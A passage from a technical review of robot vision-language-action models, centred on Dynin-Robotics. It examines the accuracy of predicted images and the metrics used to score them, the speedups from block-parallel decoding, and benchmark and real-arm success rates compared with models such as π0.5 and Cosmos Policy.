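Some models predict features instead of pictures. Features are compact sets of numbers that describe an image. A change in lighting can alter nearly every pixel showing the table, even if the banana hasn't moved. A network that predicts pixels has to reproduce the new lighting, whereas good features mostly reflect the objects and their positions.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-JEPA*, applied this idea to a vision-language model. A separate, frozen network converts future video frames into features. The vision-language model receives only the current images and the instruction, and its output has to help a predictor work out those future features. Training on robot recordings minimises

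loss = movement loss + β × feature-prediction loss,

where β sets the weight of the second part. The future frames are only targets for training and never inputs to the vision-language model. This prevents a shortcut in which the model copies information from the future instead of learning how actions change a scene. When the robot is working, the action network uses the vision-language model's output and doesn't need the predicted features.

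Feature prediction doesn't require recorded movements, so the team could also train on 220,000 videos of people handling objects. VLA-JEPA averaged 97.2% success on LIBERO and 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus. Without the human videos, the averages were 96.1% and 62.9%, so the videos helped mainly under the altered conditions of LIBERO-Plus. On a simulated Google robot, however, average success was higher without the human videos (78.4%) than with them (65.2%).

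VLA-JEPA matches Simple-WAM's score on LIBERO-Plus without predicting the future at run time, so a model can perform well under altered conditions without such prediction. The two models started from different networks and learned from different data, so the equal scores don't show that the methods are equally effective. Sun and colleagues don't report results for a version trained without the feature-prediction loss, so it's unclear how much that loss contributed.

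Other models do use predicted features while acting. *Juno* (2026) describes a model in which these features help guide the movements, and *JEPA-WAM* (2026) uses one predictor both to predict features and to help choose actions.

Features take less computation to predict than pictures, but a person can't easily read them. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial on these designs, calls this a loss of transparency. Someone looking at a goal image could notice the apple on the plate and stop the arm before it moved. This check would be useful only if the arm's movements followed the picture closely, and Lee and colleagues don't report how often they did.

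## How accurate the predicted images and descriptions are

A goal image can reveal a robot's mistake only if it is clear enough to show which fruit is on the plate. Lee and colleagues compared the network's pictures with recordings of what happened. Its predicted next frames were less accurate than a copy of the current frame, and its goal images were less accurate than those of a general image model. These results don't show whether the pictures are good enough to help a robot.

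### Three measures of similarity

The team compared predicted and recorded images with three standard measures. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, works pixel by pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and MSE is the average squared difference between matching pixels, then

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / MSE).

A higher PSNR is better. If every pixel is off by 0.1, the MSE is 0.01 and the PSNR is 20. Each 10-point increase in PSNR means the MSE is ten times smaller.

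SSIM, or structural similarity, compares the average brightness, contrast, and pattern of light and dark in small windows of the two images. Higher scores are again better, and identical images score 1.

LPIPS runs both images through a network trained to recognise objects and measures how much the network's internal features differ between them. Lower is better, and identical images score 0. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced the measure, reports that such features matched human judgements of similarity much better than PSNR and SSIM did.

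*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, points out that PSNR and SSIM can also reward blur. Suppose a gripper is equally likely to go left or right, and a pixel will be black (0) in one case and white (1) in the other. Predicting grey (0.5) gives a squared error of 0.25 in both cases. Predicting black or white gives an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.5. Grey gets the better PSNR on average, although it shows neither outcome.

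### Next frames

The test ran the pretrained network, without any post-training, on validation recordings from DROID. Because DROID was also part of the pretraining mixture, the network had already trained on recordings of the same kind, so the test doesn't show how well it predicts in a new setting.

The team compared Dynin-Robotics with MMaDA-VLA and with an earlier model from *UP-VLA* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). For reference, it also scored a copy of the last frame and a random frame.

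| Prediction | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the last frame | 31.07 | 0.953 | 0.013 |
| Dynin-Robotics | 20.79 | 0.573 | 0.299 |
| MMaDA-VLA | 17.72 | 0.533 | 0.232 |
| UP-VLA | 11.19 | 0.290 | 0.491 |
| Random frame | 8.94 | 0.155 | 0.665 |

Copying scored much better than Dynin-Robotics on all three measures. The PSNR gap of about 10 points means Dynin-Robotics had almost 11 times the squared error of copying.

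Copying scores well because very little changes between neighbouring frames. Suppose the arm's movement changes 2% of the pixels by 0.2 each. The copy is wrong only in those pixels, so its MSE is 0.02 × 0.2² = 0.0008 and its PSNR is 31, about the score in the table. A model that generates the image has to redraw the tabletop, walls and floor as well. If its image is off by 0.09 everywhere, the PSNR is about 21, even if the gripper is in exactly the right place.

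Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026), in *Persistence Floors*, studied this effect in models that predict the future. They worked out what copying scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. If the general statistics of the scene stay steady, the score is

2ρ − 1,

where ρ is the correlation between one moment and the next. At a correlation of 0.99, copying scores 0.98, and at 0.75 it scores only 0.5. The formula doesn't apply directly to PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS, but the reasoning does. Moments further apart are usually less alike, so a test that asked for the scene a second or two ahead would give copying less of an advantage.

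Surazhsky and colleagues also propose a way to express how a model compares with copying:

lift = (model's score − copy's score) / (perfect score − copy's score).

A lift of 1 means a perfect prediction, 0 means one as good as copying, and a negative value means one worse than copying. Dynin-Robotics has a lift of about −8 on SSIM and −22 on LPIPS, calculated from the table. DINO-WM, a model that predicts simulated scenes, did better than copying, with lifts between 0.57 and 0.93 on these two measures, though each of its steps spanned five simulator frames. Of 14 recent papers that report how accurate such predictions are, 11 give no reference for comparison, so the Seoul team deserves some credit for including one that its own model fails to match.

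### What the copying result leaves open

A copied frame is useless for choosing a movement because it is the same whatever the arm does. For example, copying predicts the same picture whether a candidate chunk moves the gripper towards the banana or the apple. A much less accurate image could still help if it showed the gripper moving in the right direction for each chunk.

The scores don't show whether the images from Dynin-Robotics follow the given action. A model that pictures the gripper moving correctly against a smudged background can score the same as one that pictures it moving the wrong way against a sharp background. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) treats image quality and following the action as separate requirements, and adds that following the action isn't enough if the pictured scene is physically impossible.

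One way to test this is to evaluate only the part of the image that shows the robot. *XEWorld* (2026) describes calculating LPIPS inside a box around the robot and checking how well the predicted robot's outline matches the real one. A more direct test would be to give the network the same starting image with two opposite movements and measure whether the predicted gripper moves in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues show example predicted frames and acknowledge that changes caused by the action need to be evaluated separately, but they report no such measurement.

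Some of the error may also come from the frozen tokenizer, which limits how much fine detail an image can keep. *ACTS* (2026) removes this effect from its evaluation by passing the real frames through the same kind of compression before comparing them with the predictions. The Seoul team could estimate how well the main network would score with perfect token predictions by running the real next frames through its tokenizer and scoring the result. Without that figure, it is unclear how much of the gap better robot training could close.

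### An uneven comparison with other robot models

Dynin-Robotics beat UP-VLA on all three measures. It beat MMaDA-VLA on two but did worse on LPIPS. However, the models weren't doing the same task. Dynin-Robotics received the recorded movements the arm was about to make, whereas UP-VLA predicts a future image from the current image and the instruction alone. MMaDA-VLA predicts the movements and the image together, and its image shows the scene after a whole chunk of movements, not one step later. Lee and colleagues state that each model used its own prediction method, but they don't explain how they dealt with these differences.

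The training data also differed. About half of MMaDA-VLA's pretraining samples came from DROID (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *MMaDA-VLA*). UP-VLA learned image prediction from 25,000 demonstrations in another collection, Bridge. Its developers noticed that in an unfamiliar simulated scene it tended to give the background colours from its training data, which greatly lowers scores on whole-image measures such as PSNR. This may partly explain why its PSNR on DROID was only about 2 points above that of a random frame.

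The LPIPS result could mean that MMaDA-VLA's images look more natural to a person, although their pixels differ more from the recording. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the gripper and small objects are often blurred in these images.

### Predicted movements on the same recordings

The team also compared the models' predicted movements with the recorded ones, without running a robot. It counted how often a prediction was within 0.1 of the recorded value, on the scale from −1 to 1, and calculated the average error.

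| Model | Within 0.1 of the recording | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Dynin-Robotics | 33.3% | 0.211 |
| MMaDA-VLA | 32.0% | 0.307 |
| UP-VLA | 29.5% | 0.249 |

Dynin-Robotics was best on both measures, though its lead in accuracy was small. If the scale covers −20 to +20 mm, an average error of 0.211 is about 4 mm per movement. The error was roughly ten times the 0.02 that the network reached on VLABench after post-training with 32 bins. Some of the error may be harmless, because a person steering the robot could have chosen a different movement that worked equally well.

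This test has no simple baseline like the copied frame. UP-VLA scored within 4 points of Dynin-Robotics, even though UP-VLA's published training didn't include DROID. Many of the recorded values may therefore be easy to guess, perhaps because the arm barely moves in some directions. Scoring a constant prediction of no movement would show how much of the 33.3% reflects skill.

### Goal images

The team scored the goal images against the last frame of each recording and compared Dynin-Robotics with BAGEL, Show-o2 and MMaDA, three general models for text and images. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025) introduced BAGEL, which can edit a picture according to written instructions. Dynin-Omni descends from MMaDA.

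| Model | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 13.48 | 0.501 | 0.363 |
| Dynin-Robotics | 10.71 | 0.283 | 0.472 |
| Show-o2 | 8.75 | 0.185 | 0.728 |
| MMaDA | 8.67 | 0.206 | 0.763 |

BAGEL was best on every measure, and Dynin-Robotics had almost twice its squared error. On next frames, BAGEL also had better SSIM (0.641) and LPIPS (0.157), but Dynin-Robotics had the higher PSNR. The team doesn't explain how it described the movements to BAGEL or whether it trained BAGEL on any robot recordings.

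In the next-frame test, Show-o2 and MMaDA scored about as badly as a random frame. Dynin-Robotics clearly draws robot scenes better than its ancestor, but the team doesn't report a score for Dynin-Omni, so the gain could come from either the robot recordings or the earlier image-editing training.

The goal-image test also lacks a baseline that copies the first frame. Such a copy would show the task before it started, but it might still score well because the room stays the same. An image editor that leaves most of the picture unchanged would have the same advantage, which could explain part of BAGEL's lead.

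### When a correct picture scores badly

A goal image can also differ from the recording and still be correct, as with the cube stack that could stand on either side of the table.

The measures can even score a picture of failure above a picture of success. Suppose the recorded stack covers 3% of the image and differs from the table behind it by 0.5 in brightness. A picture with an identical stack elsewhere on the table is wrong both where the recorded stack is missing and where the new one stands. Its MSE is 0.06 × 0.5² = 0.015, for a PSNR of about 18. A picture with no stack is wrong only where the recorded stack is missing, so its MSE is 0.0075 and its PSNR is about 21.

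A better test would be whether the pictured scene satisfies the instruction. *See, Plan, Predict* (2022) tested predicted videos this way because the usual measures didn't reliably show whether an action had been completed. It used one classifier to identify the character in the picture and another to identify its colour, then compared the results with the task.

For Dynin-Robotics, the test could work as follows:

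1. The network generates a goal image from the first frame and the instruction.
2. A person or a separate vision-language model sees the first frame, the instruction and the goal image, but not the recorded ending.
3. The judge decides whether the scene meets the condition, such as red at the bottom, then blue, green and yellow.
4. The judge also checks that no cube has vanished, changed colour or appeared from nowhere.

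The result would be the share of goal images that pass. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) describes a similar check for visual faults, in which a vision-language model sees the starting frame and the generated frames but no real future frames. The judge also needs testing, for example on real final frames from successful and failed attempts. In *PiL-World* (2026), judges label both predicted and real attempts as successes or failures, which gives two success rates to compare.

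### Descriptions of what the arm did

The evidence is weakest for instruction reconstruction, where the team shows six selected outputs for DROID recordings and reports no score. One output is an instruction to fold the cloth on the table, and another is to take a Pepsi can from the middle drawer and place it on the counter. The second is impressive because it combines two actions in the right order and names both locations. A third output refers only to a "purple object" going into a bowl.

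These examples show that the network can produce sensible descriptions, but not how often it does. Lee and colleagues describe comparing the descriptions with the recorded instructions as a next step. Requiring the exact words to match would be too strict, since "pick up the yellow cup" and "grab the cup" can describe the same recording. Scoring the object, the action and the destination separately would be fairer, and would show whether the network more often gets the object or the action wrong.

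### From picture quality to control

Researchers have doubted for some time that measures of predicted images indicate how well a robot will perform. *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (2023) therefore supplies tasks and planning software so that researchers can plug in different video predictors and compare how well each works for control.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, tested whether the look of a predicted image can help a robot choose between movements. They had Cosmos Policy propose four chunks at each decision in 24 simulated tasks, and a scoring rule picked one by its predicted image. With a single proposal, the robot succeeded in 65.9% of attempts. Choosing by SSIM, which couldn't measure accuracy here because the real future hadn't happened yet, gave 65.5%. Asking a vision-language model whether the image fitted the task gave 64.9%.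 The best rule, Cosmos Policy's own estimate of value, gave 66.8%, a gain that could be due to chance.

Choosing better proposals could have raised the success rate. In a separate experiment, the researchers returned the simulator to 48 recorded moments and tried 16 proposals from each. Picking at random would have succeeded 68.9% of the time, and picking a working proposal whenever there was one would have succeeded 79.2% of the time. But at only six of the 48 moments did some proposals succeed and others fail, so a scoring rule could rarely make a difference. Two rules that asked a vision-language model for a rating also gave all four proposals the same score in 60% and 79% of decisions. A model that can tell a finished stack from a collapsed one may still rate too coarsely to compare movements lasting a fraction of a second.

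The DROID scores are even weaker evidence about robot control, because they come from the pretrained network, whereas separately post-trained copies controlled the robots in VLABench and on the real arm. A copy post-trained on images of simulated fruit may predict those images much more accurately than DROID scenes. The poor scores therefore can't explain why the default procedure didn't help on VLABench, and they don't contradict the higher success rates when the network combined goal images with next-frame prediction.

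To see whether image accuracy is linked to task success, the team could save the goal image from every VLABench attempt, have a judge mark whether it shows the right fruit, and compare success rates for right and wrong images. Because easy scenes might improve both the images and the movements, the team would also need to swap in wrong images and see whether the arm reaches for the wrong fruit.

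## Making action selection fast enough for a robot

The basic version of Dynin-Robotics takes 3,796 milliseconds to produce a chunk of five movements. On the team's real arm, those movements last 333 milliseconds, so the arm would stand still for at least 3.4 seconds before the next chunk. A stacking attempt takes 60 chunks, so running the network alone would take almost four minutes.

The basic decoder is slow because it runs the whole network 35 times per chunk, once for each movement token, and each pass takes about 108 milliseconds. Lee and colleagues reduced the number of passes and the time per pass. Their fastest version produces a chunk in 130 milliseconds.

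### Keeping several tokens per pass

In each pass, the network predicts all the movement tokens that are still hidden, but the basic decoder keeps only one prediction. Block-parallel decoding can keep several. It divides the 35 tokens into blocks and finishes one block before starting the next. A block of 7 tokens covers one movement, and a block of 35 covers the whole chunk.

Within a block, the software keeps the predictions whose probability exceeds a threshold, which the team set at 0.9 when it measured accuracy. For example, if the first movement is a descent towards a cube, the network might give six of the movement's seven tokens a probability above 0.95, but the token for sideways distance only 0.6. The software keeps the six and hides the seventh again, and the network predicts the seventh in the next pass with the other six visible.

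Five blocks need at least five passes, and the network averaged 5.14, so it usually filled in a whole movement in one pass. With a single block of 35, it averaged 1.73 passes, which means it finished some chunks in one.

The threshold also reduces the risk that tokens filled in at the same time will conflict. If the gripper can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, all five movements have to go the same way. When left and right are equally likely for a token, each has a probability of about 0.5, so the token normally stays hidden until other tokens determine the side.

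### Reusing earlier calculations

The camera image and the instruction stay the same while the network fills in a chunk, so processing them again in every pass seems wasteful. In a left-to-right language model, the software can store its calculations for earlier tokens and reuse them exactly, because later tokens never affect those calculations.

In a masked diffusion model, the internal representation of each token depends on all the others, including those that come later. When the model fills in "closed" for the gripper, its representation of the camera image also changes slightly, so a stored copy of that representation is out of date. Reusing the copy saves computation but only approximates the result of a full pass.

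The Seoul team built its fast decoder on dInfer, software from Ant Group and several Chinese universities. *dInfer* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2025) limits the error by recalculating the tokens near the current block in each pass and refreshing everything once the block is complete. It also compiles the network, merging many small operations into fewer large ones, and records the sequence of operations so the graphics processor can replay it with less waiting.

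Their tests on a text model give some idea of how much the approximation lowers scores. With the earlier method from *Fast-dLLM*, reusing stored calculations raised the speed from 64 to 111 tokens a second but lowered the average score on six tests from 53.5 to 52.2. dInfer reached 681 tokens a second with reuse and scored 54.0. These tests generated long texts on eight processors, so the figures don't transfer directly to generating 35 movement tokens on one processor.

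### Speed and success on LIBERO-Goal

Lee and colleagues compared three decoders on LIBERO-Goal, one of LIBERO's task groups. They measured the share of correct tokens on recorded movements kept out of training.

| Decoder | Passes per chunk | Time per chunk | Time per movement | Correct tokens | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35 | 3,795.7 ms | 759.1 ms | 99.75% | 97.8% ± 0.4 |
| Blocks of 7 | 5.14 | 383.6 ms | 76.7 ms | 99.82% | 97.7% ± 0.2 |
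| Blocks of 35 | 1.73 | 130.2 ms | 26.0 ms | 99.46% | 97.2% ± 0.4 |

The speedup with blocks of 35 is 3,795.7 / 130.2 = 29.15, which the team rounds to 29.2. It has two parts:

(35 / 1.73) × (108.4 ms / 75.3 ms) ≈ 20.2 × 1.44 ≈ 29.2.

The first factor comes from running the network fewer times, and the second from making each pass faster. Most of the gain therefore comes from keeping more tokens per pass.

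Reusing work between passes may have contributed very little to the speedup. The average pass took 74.6 milliseconds with blocks of 7, which need more passes, and 75.3 with blocks of 35. If reuse saved much time, the average should be clearly lower with five passes than with one or two, because only the first pass for a chunk has to process the whole context of 2,048 tokens, and later passes can reuse most of that work. Compilation may explain most of the drop from 108 milliseconds, but the team doesn't time the improvements separately.

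The faster decoders did almost as well as the basic one. With blocks of 35, the network got about one token wrong in every five chunks, compared with one in every twelve for the basic decoder. The average movement error rose by 0.00015 on the scale from −1 to 1, or 0.003 mm if the scale covers −20 to +20 mm. The success rate fell by 0.6 percentage points, not much more than the reported standard deviation of 0.4. The team doesn't state how many runs the standard deviation is based on.

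Simulated tests can also miss effects of faster decoding. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, checked seven robot benchmarks, including LIBERO, and found 22 bugs. One RoboTwin task told the robot to put a shoe on a mat without saying which way it should face, but the benchmark rejected shoes that faced the wrong way. The original model scored 65% and an accelerated version 68%. After the correction, the original scored 74% and the accelerated version 69%. Chen and colleagues also warn that simulators can hide the jitter that acceleration adds to a robot's movements. The LIBERO-Goal results are good evidence that block-parallel decoding preserves success in that simulator, but they don't show how smoothly a real arm would move.

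### A controller that learns which tokens to redo

A fixed threshold is the same for every token, but a small error in the gripper's height may matter more just before a grasp than in open space. Lee and colleagues therefore describe a second, small network, the controller, that learns which predictions to keep and which to redo. They train it by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries tasks and the software adjusts the controller, but not the main network, to earn more reward.

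After each pass, the controller receives the main network's internal description of each new prediction, several measures of confidence, and the number of the current pass. It then makes two choices:

1. It chooses how many of the new predictions to redo.
2. It scores the positions and selects that many of them.

Splitting the decision keeps it manageable. With 35 hidden tokens, there are about 34 billion possible sets of tokens to redo, but only 35 possibilities for how many to redo, from 0 to 34. Redoing all 35 isn't allowed, so every pass settles at least one token and the process always ends.

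The training maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ × (task reward − a × passes − b),

where the sum covers the steps of an attempt and γ reduces the weight of later steps. The penalty a discourages extra passes, and b discourages long attempts. A high value of a would favour a fast controller that accepts doubtful tokens, while a low value would favour more checking. The team doesn't give the values it used.

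Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't isolate the controller's contribution. They mention the confidence threshold but not the controller when describing the timed decoders, so the 29.2-fold speedup doesn't appear to depend on the controller. Running the same network with the threshold and then with the controller, and comparing the number of passes and the success rate, would show whether the controller is useful.

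### Time per movement and time to react

The 26 milliseconds per movement in the table is an average over a chunk. The robot takes longer than that to respond to a new image, because the network has to produce the whole chunk before the arm can start on it.

If a cube slips just after the camera takes an image, and the camera takes another only after the arm has made all five movements, the arm can't begin to respond for 593 milliseconds. With blocks of 35, the network takes 130 milliseconds to finish the current chunk, the arm takes 333 to carry it out, and the network takes another 130 to produce the next one. Taking a new image after every movement would cut the delay to 130 + 67 + 130 = 327 milliseconds, but the arm would make only about five movements a second.

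*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) treats running a robot model ten times per second as acceptable and 100 times as high performance. Dynin-Robotics is still a little slow by that standard, producing 7.7 chunks per second with blocks of 35 and 2.6 with blocks of 7.

The robot can avoid pauses if the software requests the next chunk while the arm is still carrying out the current one. Waseem and Hassan (2026), in *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?*, calculate the time available as

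time available = movements still waiting × time per movement.

Waseem and Hassan request the next chunk when about half of the current one remains. For a chunk of five, that leaves two movements, or 133 milliseconds at 15 movements a second. Blocks of 35 meet this limit with 3 milliseconds to spare, which is less than the 5% they set aside for delays in their examples. An earlier request would leave more time. Blocks of 7 take 384 milliseconds and the whole chunk lasts only 333, so they can't keep up however early the request comes.

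The drawback of requesting a chunk early is that its movements are based on an older image. In *Beyond LLM Serving*, Jung, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in 43,200 simulated attempts in which the robot kept moving while the model computed. They raised the share of the current chunk remaining when the next one was requested from 10% to 50%, and shortened the time between movements to match. Attempts finished up to 3.9 times as fast but succeeded less often. With an RTX 4090 graphics card, the success rate fell by 15 to 20 percentage points for π0.5 and another robot model, OpenVLA-OFT, and by 31 to 49 for GR00T N1.6 and Cosmos Policy.

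Ordinary simulated tests pause the scene while the model computes. This would explain how the basic decoder succeeded in 97.8% of attempts despite needing almost four seconds per chunk. Lee and colleagues report no test in which the simulation keeps running, and they don't say which decoder they used on the real arm.

### What the timing leaves out

The team timed the decoders on a single NVIDIA B200, a powerful data-centre processor. A computer that fits on a robot can be much slower. Jung and colleagues found that π0.5's longest response time in each attempt averaged 136 milliseconds on the RTX 4090 and 457 on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer designed for robots. The speedup may also differ on other hardware, since Waseem and Hassan found that compiling GR00T made it faster on one processor and slower on another.

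The measurements also leave out the camera, communication with the robot, and the movements themselves. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), π0.5 needed about 97 milliseconds of computing per chunk, but the total delay was 109 milliseconds for a stationary robot and 139 for a mobile one. With the same overhead, Dynin-Robotics using blocks of 35 would take between 142 and 172 milliseconds.

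The timing also excludes generating the goal image. The team doesn't state how many passes this takes, but ten passes of 75 milliseconds each would add 0.75 seconds. That delay is tolerable once at the start of an attempt, but not for every chunk of actions.

Goal-guided joint denoising made good use of the predicted images and was one of the two best procedures on VLABench, but it is harder to make fast because the network must also fill in a next frame for every chunk. It takes about four seconds per chunk without acceleration, and the team reports no accelerated time, so it is unknown whether it can run fast enough for a real arm.

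### The speed listed for π0.5

Lee and colleagues also compare the speed of Dynin-Robotics with that of other robot models, in action values per second. Each movement counts as seven values. They list 268.8 for Dynin-Robotics with blocks of 35, 19.1 for OpenVLA-OFT and 7.35 for π0.5. Taken literally, the last figure would mean that π0.5 produces about one movement a second.

The speed listed for π0.5 is hard to reconcile with its developers' measurements of the previous model, π0. *π0* (2024) reports 73 milliseconds for a whole chunk on an RTX 4090, with three cameras and ten flow-matching steps. According to Jiang and colleagues, π0's original chunk has 50 movements. Even if only five counted, at seven values each, the speed would be 35 / 0.073 ≈ 480 values a second, about 65 times the figure listed for π0.5.

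π0 and π0.5 are different models, but measurements of π0.5 itself also contradict the listed speed. Waseem and Hassan timed it without compilation on an H100, an older data-centre processor than the B200, and it took 111.6 milliseconds for ten movements, or about 627 values a second. Differences in set-up can matter a great deal. Jung and colleagues found that compilation made π0.5's action network almost eight times as fast, for instance. But the H100 measurement already excludes that advantage.

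A mix-up of units is the most likely explanation. If the reported speeds are in whole chunks per second, π0.5's 7.35 means it took 136 milliseconds per chunk, and OpenVLA-OFT would have taken 52. Those times are about 1.2 times the 111.6 and 42.4 milliseconds that Waseem and Hassan measured. The figures for Dynin-Robotics fit the stated unit, since 35 values in 130.2 milliseconds is 268.8 values per second. Lee and colleagues don't give the chunk length, number of flow-matching steps or compilation setting they used for π0.5, so readers can't confirm the explanation from the paper.

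If it is right, π0.5 and the fastest Dynin-Robotics decoder take almost the same time per chunk. With ten movements in each chunk, as in Waseem and Hassan's test, π0.5 would produce about 515 values a second, nearly twice as many as Dynin-Robotics.

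## Test results in simulation and on a real arm

On a real arm, Dynin-Robotics had the highest average success rate of the five models the Seoul team tested, 1.5 points ahead of π0.5. In simulation, it came close to the best published scores on LIBERO but fell well behind the strongest model on a harder benchmark that adds disturbances to the same tasks.

### Near the ceiling on LIBERO

LIBERO's standard tasks come in four groups. In the Spatial group, the robot has to find an object by its position, such as a bowl next to a plate. The Object group changes what the robot must pick up, the Goal group changes what it must do with the same objects, and the Long group combines several steps in one task.

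Dynin-Robotics had an average success rate of 98.1% over the four groups. The table compares its success rates, in percent, with those of some other models, including ABot-M0, which has the highest average in the Seoul team's list. Yandan Yang, Shuang Zeng and colleagues released ABot-M0 in February 2026.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABot-M0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
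| Cosmos Policy | 98.1 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 97.6 | 98.5 |
| Dynin-Robotics | 98.9 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 95.8 | 98.1 |
| MMaDA-VLA | 98.8 | 99.8 | 98.0 | 95.2 | 98.0 |
| Fast-WAM | 98.2 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 97.6 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 97.7 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 97.0 |
| π0.5 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| UD-VLA | 94.1 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 89.6 | 92.7 |
| WorldVLA | 87.6 | 96.2 | 83.4 | 60.0 | 81.8 |

Very few failures separate the top models. At these rates, ABot-M0 would fail about 14 times in 1,000 attempts and Dynin-Robotics about 19 times. If each model made 500 attempts per group, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the 0.5-point gap doesn't show that either is better. π0.5 trails Dynin-Robotics by 1.2 points, mostly because of the Long group, and that gap is about 2.5 standard errors under the same assumption.

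The models were also trained differently, and the team combined its own results with figures from other papers. Published figures for the same model can differ by more than the gaps between scores in the table, as the two published LIBERO averages for Mimic-Video do.

The LIBERO results show that a network can learn to draw pictures and describe recordings and still control a simulated arm about as well as more specialised models. They don't show that the extra abilities help, because MMaDA-VLA, which uses the same basic method without separate next-frame prediction, averages only 0.1 points lower.

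The team used goal-guided decoding on LIBERO and reports no action-only result for comparison. The 97.8% score on the Goal group matches the slow basic decoder's result in the speed test, so the team probably used that decoder for these results.

### The same tasks, disturbed

Senyu Fei, Siyin Wang and colleagues released LIBERO-Plus in October 2025 to test how well models with such high scores handle small changes to the tasks. It alters the LIBERO tasks in seven ways, such as moving the camera or starting the arm in a different position. The Seoul team tested its LIBERO-trained network on LIBERO-Plus without further training, using the same goal-guided procedure. The table compares its success rates, in percent, with those of two other models.

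| What changes | Dynin-Robotics | ABot-M0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 59.8 | 60.4 | 56.4 |
| Arm's starting position | 48.2 | 67.9 | 31.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 85.0 | 86.4 | 79.5 |
| Lighting | 83.5 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| Background | 84.6 | 91.6 | 93.3 |
| Noise in the image | 78.2 | 86.4 | 75.8 |
| Layout of the objects | 71.8 | 82.6 | 74.2 |
| Average | 73.0 | 81.6 | 71.4 |

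Dynin-Robotics and ABot-M0 were half a point apart on LIBERO, but here the gap is 8.6 points. Other models fell much further. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, dropped from 94.4% on LIBERO to 56.1%, and WorldVLA dropped from 81.8% to 25.6%. A high LIBERO score is evidently a poor predictor of how well a model handles a moved camera or different lighting.

When the camera was moved, Dynin-Robotics and ABot-M0 each scored about 38 points below their LIBERO averages. This is unsurprising for models that learned from a fixed view. If the camera moves around the table, a movement that used to carry the gripper towards the left of the image may carry it towards the back, and the model has to infer the new relation between movement and image from the picture alone.

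The arm's starting position accounts for about a third of the gap to ABot-M0. Dynin-Robotics may do worse here because it receives no measurement of the hand's position and has to estimate it from the images. Starting from an unusual position also takes the arm through views that the training recordings didn't contain. The team tested neither explanation.

The same category accounts for the lead over OpenVLA-OFT. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT would average 78.0% to Dynin-Robotics's 77.2%, because it performs better when the lighting, background or layout changes.

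LIBERO-Plus would have been a good test of the goal image, but the Seoul team reports no action-only run on it, so the 73.0% result doesn't show whether the image helps or hurts. It might help, because in experiments by Zhou and colleagues, access to predicted future frames raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 14 points, though it made almost no difference on LIBERO. It could also hurt, because the network generates the goal image from the first camera image, and if an unusual viewpoint causes an error, that error remains for the whole attempt.

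Simple-WAM and VLA-JEPA, which are not on the team's list, both averaged 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, although their averages may weight the seven categories differently. The list also has no LIBERO-Plus scores for the four models the team later tested on the real arm.

The team compared Dynin-Robotics with two other models, π0.5 and Mimic-Video, on VLABench during the first 30,000 steps of post-training. Dynin-Robotics did much better than Mimic-Video at picking the right fruit. Its rank among the three at inserting flowers changed with the amount of training and the wording of the instruction.

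### Five models on one arm

The team ran the physical test on one Franka Research 3 arm in one workspace. They compared Dynin-Robotics with two models built on vision-language models (π0.5 and GR00T N1.6) and two built on a video generator (Cosmos Policy and Mimic-Video).

The success rates on the four tasks, in percent, were as follows.

| Model | Place fruit | Sort cubes | Stack, any order | Stack, given order | Average |
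|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynin-Robotics | 97.5 | 85.5 | 62.0 | 68.5 | 78.4 |
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 83.5 | 63.5 | 64.0 | 76.9 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.0 | 87.0 | 67.5 | 42.0 | 73.6 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 73.0 |
| Mimic-Video | 96.5 | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 | 71.1 |

All five models could place fruit, and four succeeded at least 96.5% of the time. Stacking was much harder. The best model failed almost a third of its attempts to build a stack in any order, and Dynin-Robotics failed 38%.

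### First place depends on the colour order

Cosmos Policy had the best result on three of the four tasks. It came third overall because it succeeded in only 42.0% of attempts at the fourth, in which the instruction specified the stacking order. The next table excludes that task from the average and shows how each model's stacking rate changed when the order mattered.

| Model | Average, all four tasks | Average without ordered stacking | Change when the order is given |
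|---|---|---|---|
| Dynin-Robotics | 78.4 | 81.7 | +6.5 |
| π0.5 | 76.9 | 81.2 | +0.5 |
| Cosmos Policy | 73.6 | 84.2 | −25.5 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 73.0 | 76.2 | +4.0 |
| Mimic-Video | 71.1 | 81.7 | −24.5 |

Without ordered stacking, Cosmos Policy leads by 2.5 points, and Dynin-Robotics ties with Mimic-Video, the model that came last overall.

The original ranking is still fair, since following an instruction is part of the job. Stacking is two of the four tasks, and so half of the average, but Dynin-Robotics would still come first if fruit, sorting and stacking each counted for a third. It would average 82.8%, against 81.3% for π0.5 and 79.9% for Cosmos Policy. Cosmos Policy would lead only if ordered stacking counted for less than about 9% of the total. The overall ranking is misleading, though, for someone whose robot will never have to follow a specified order.

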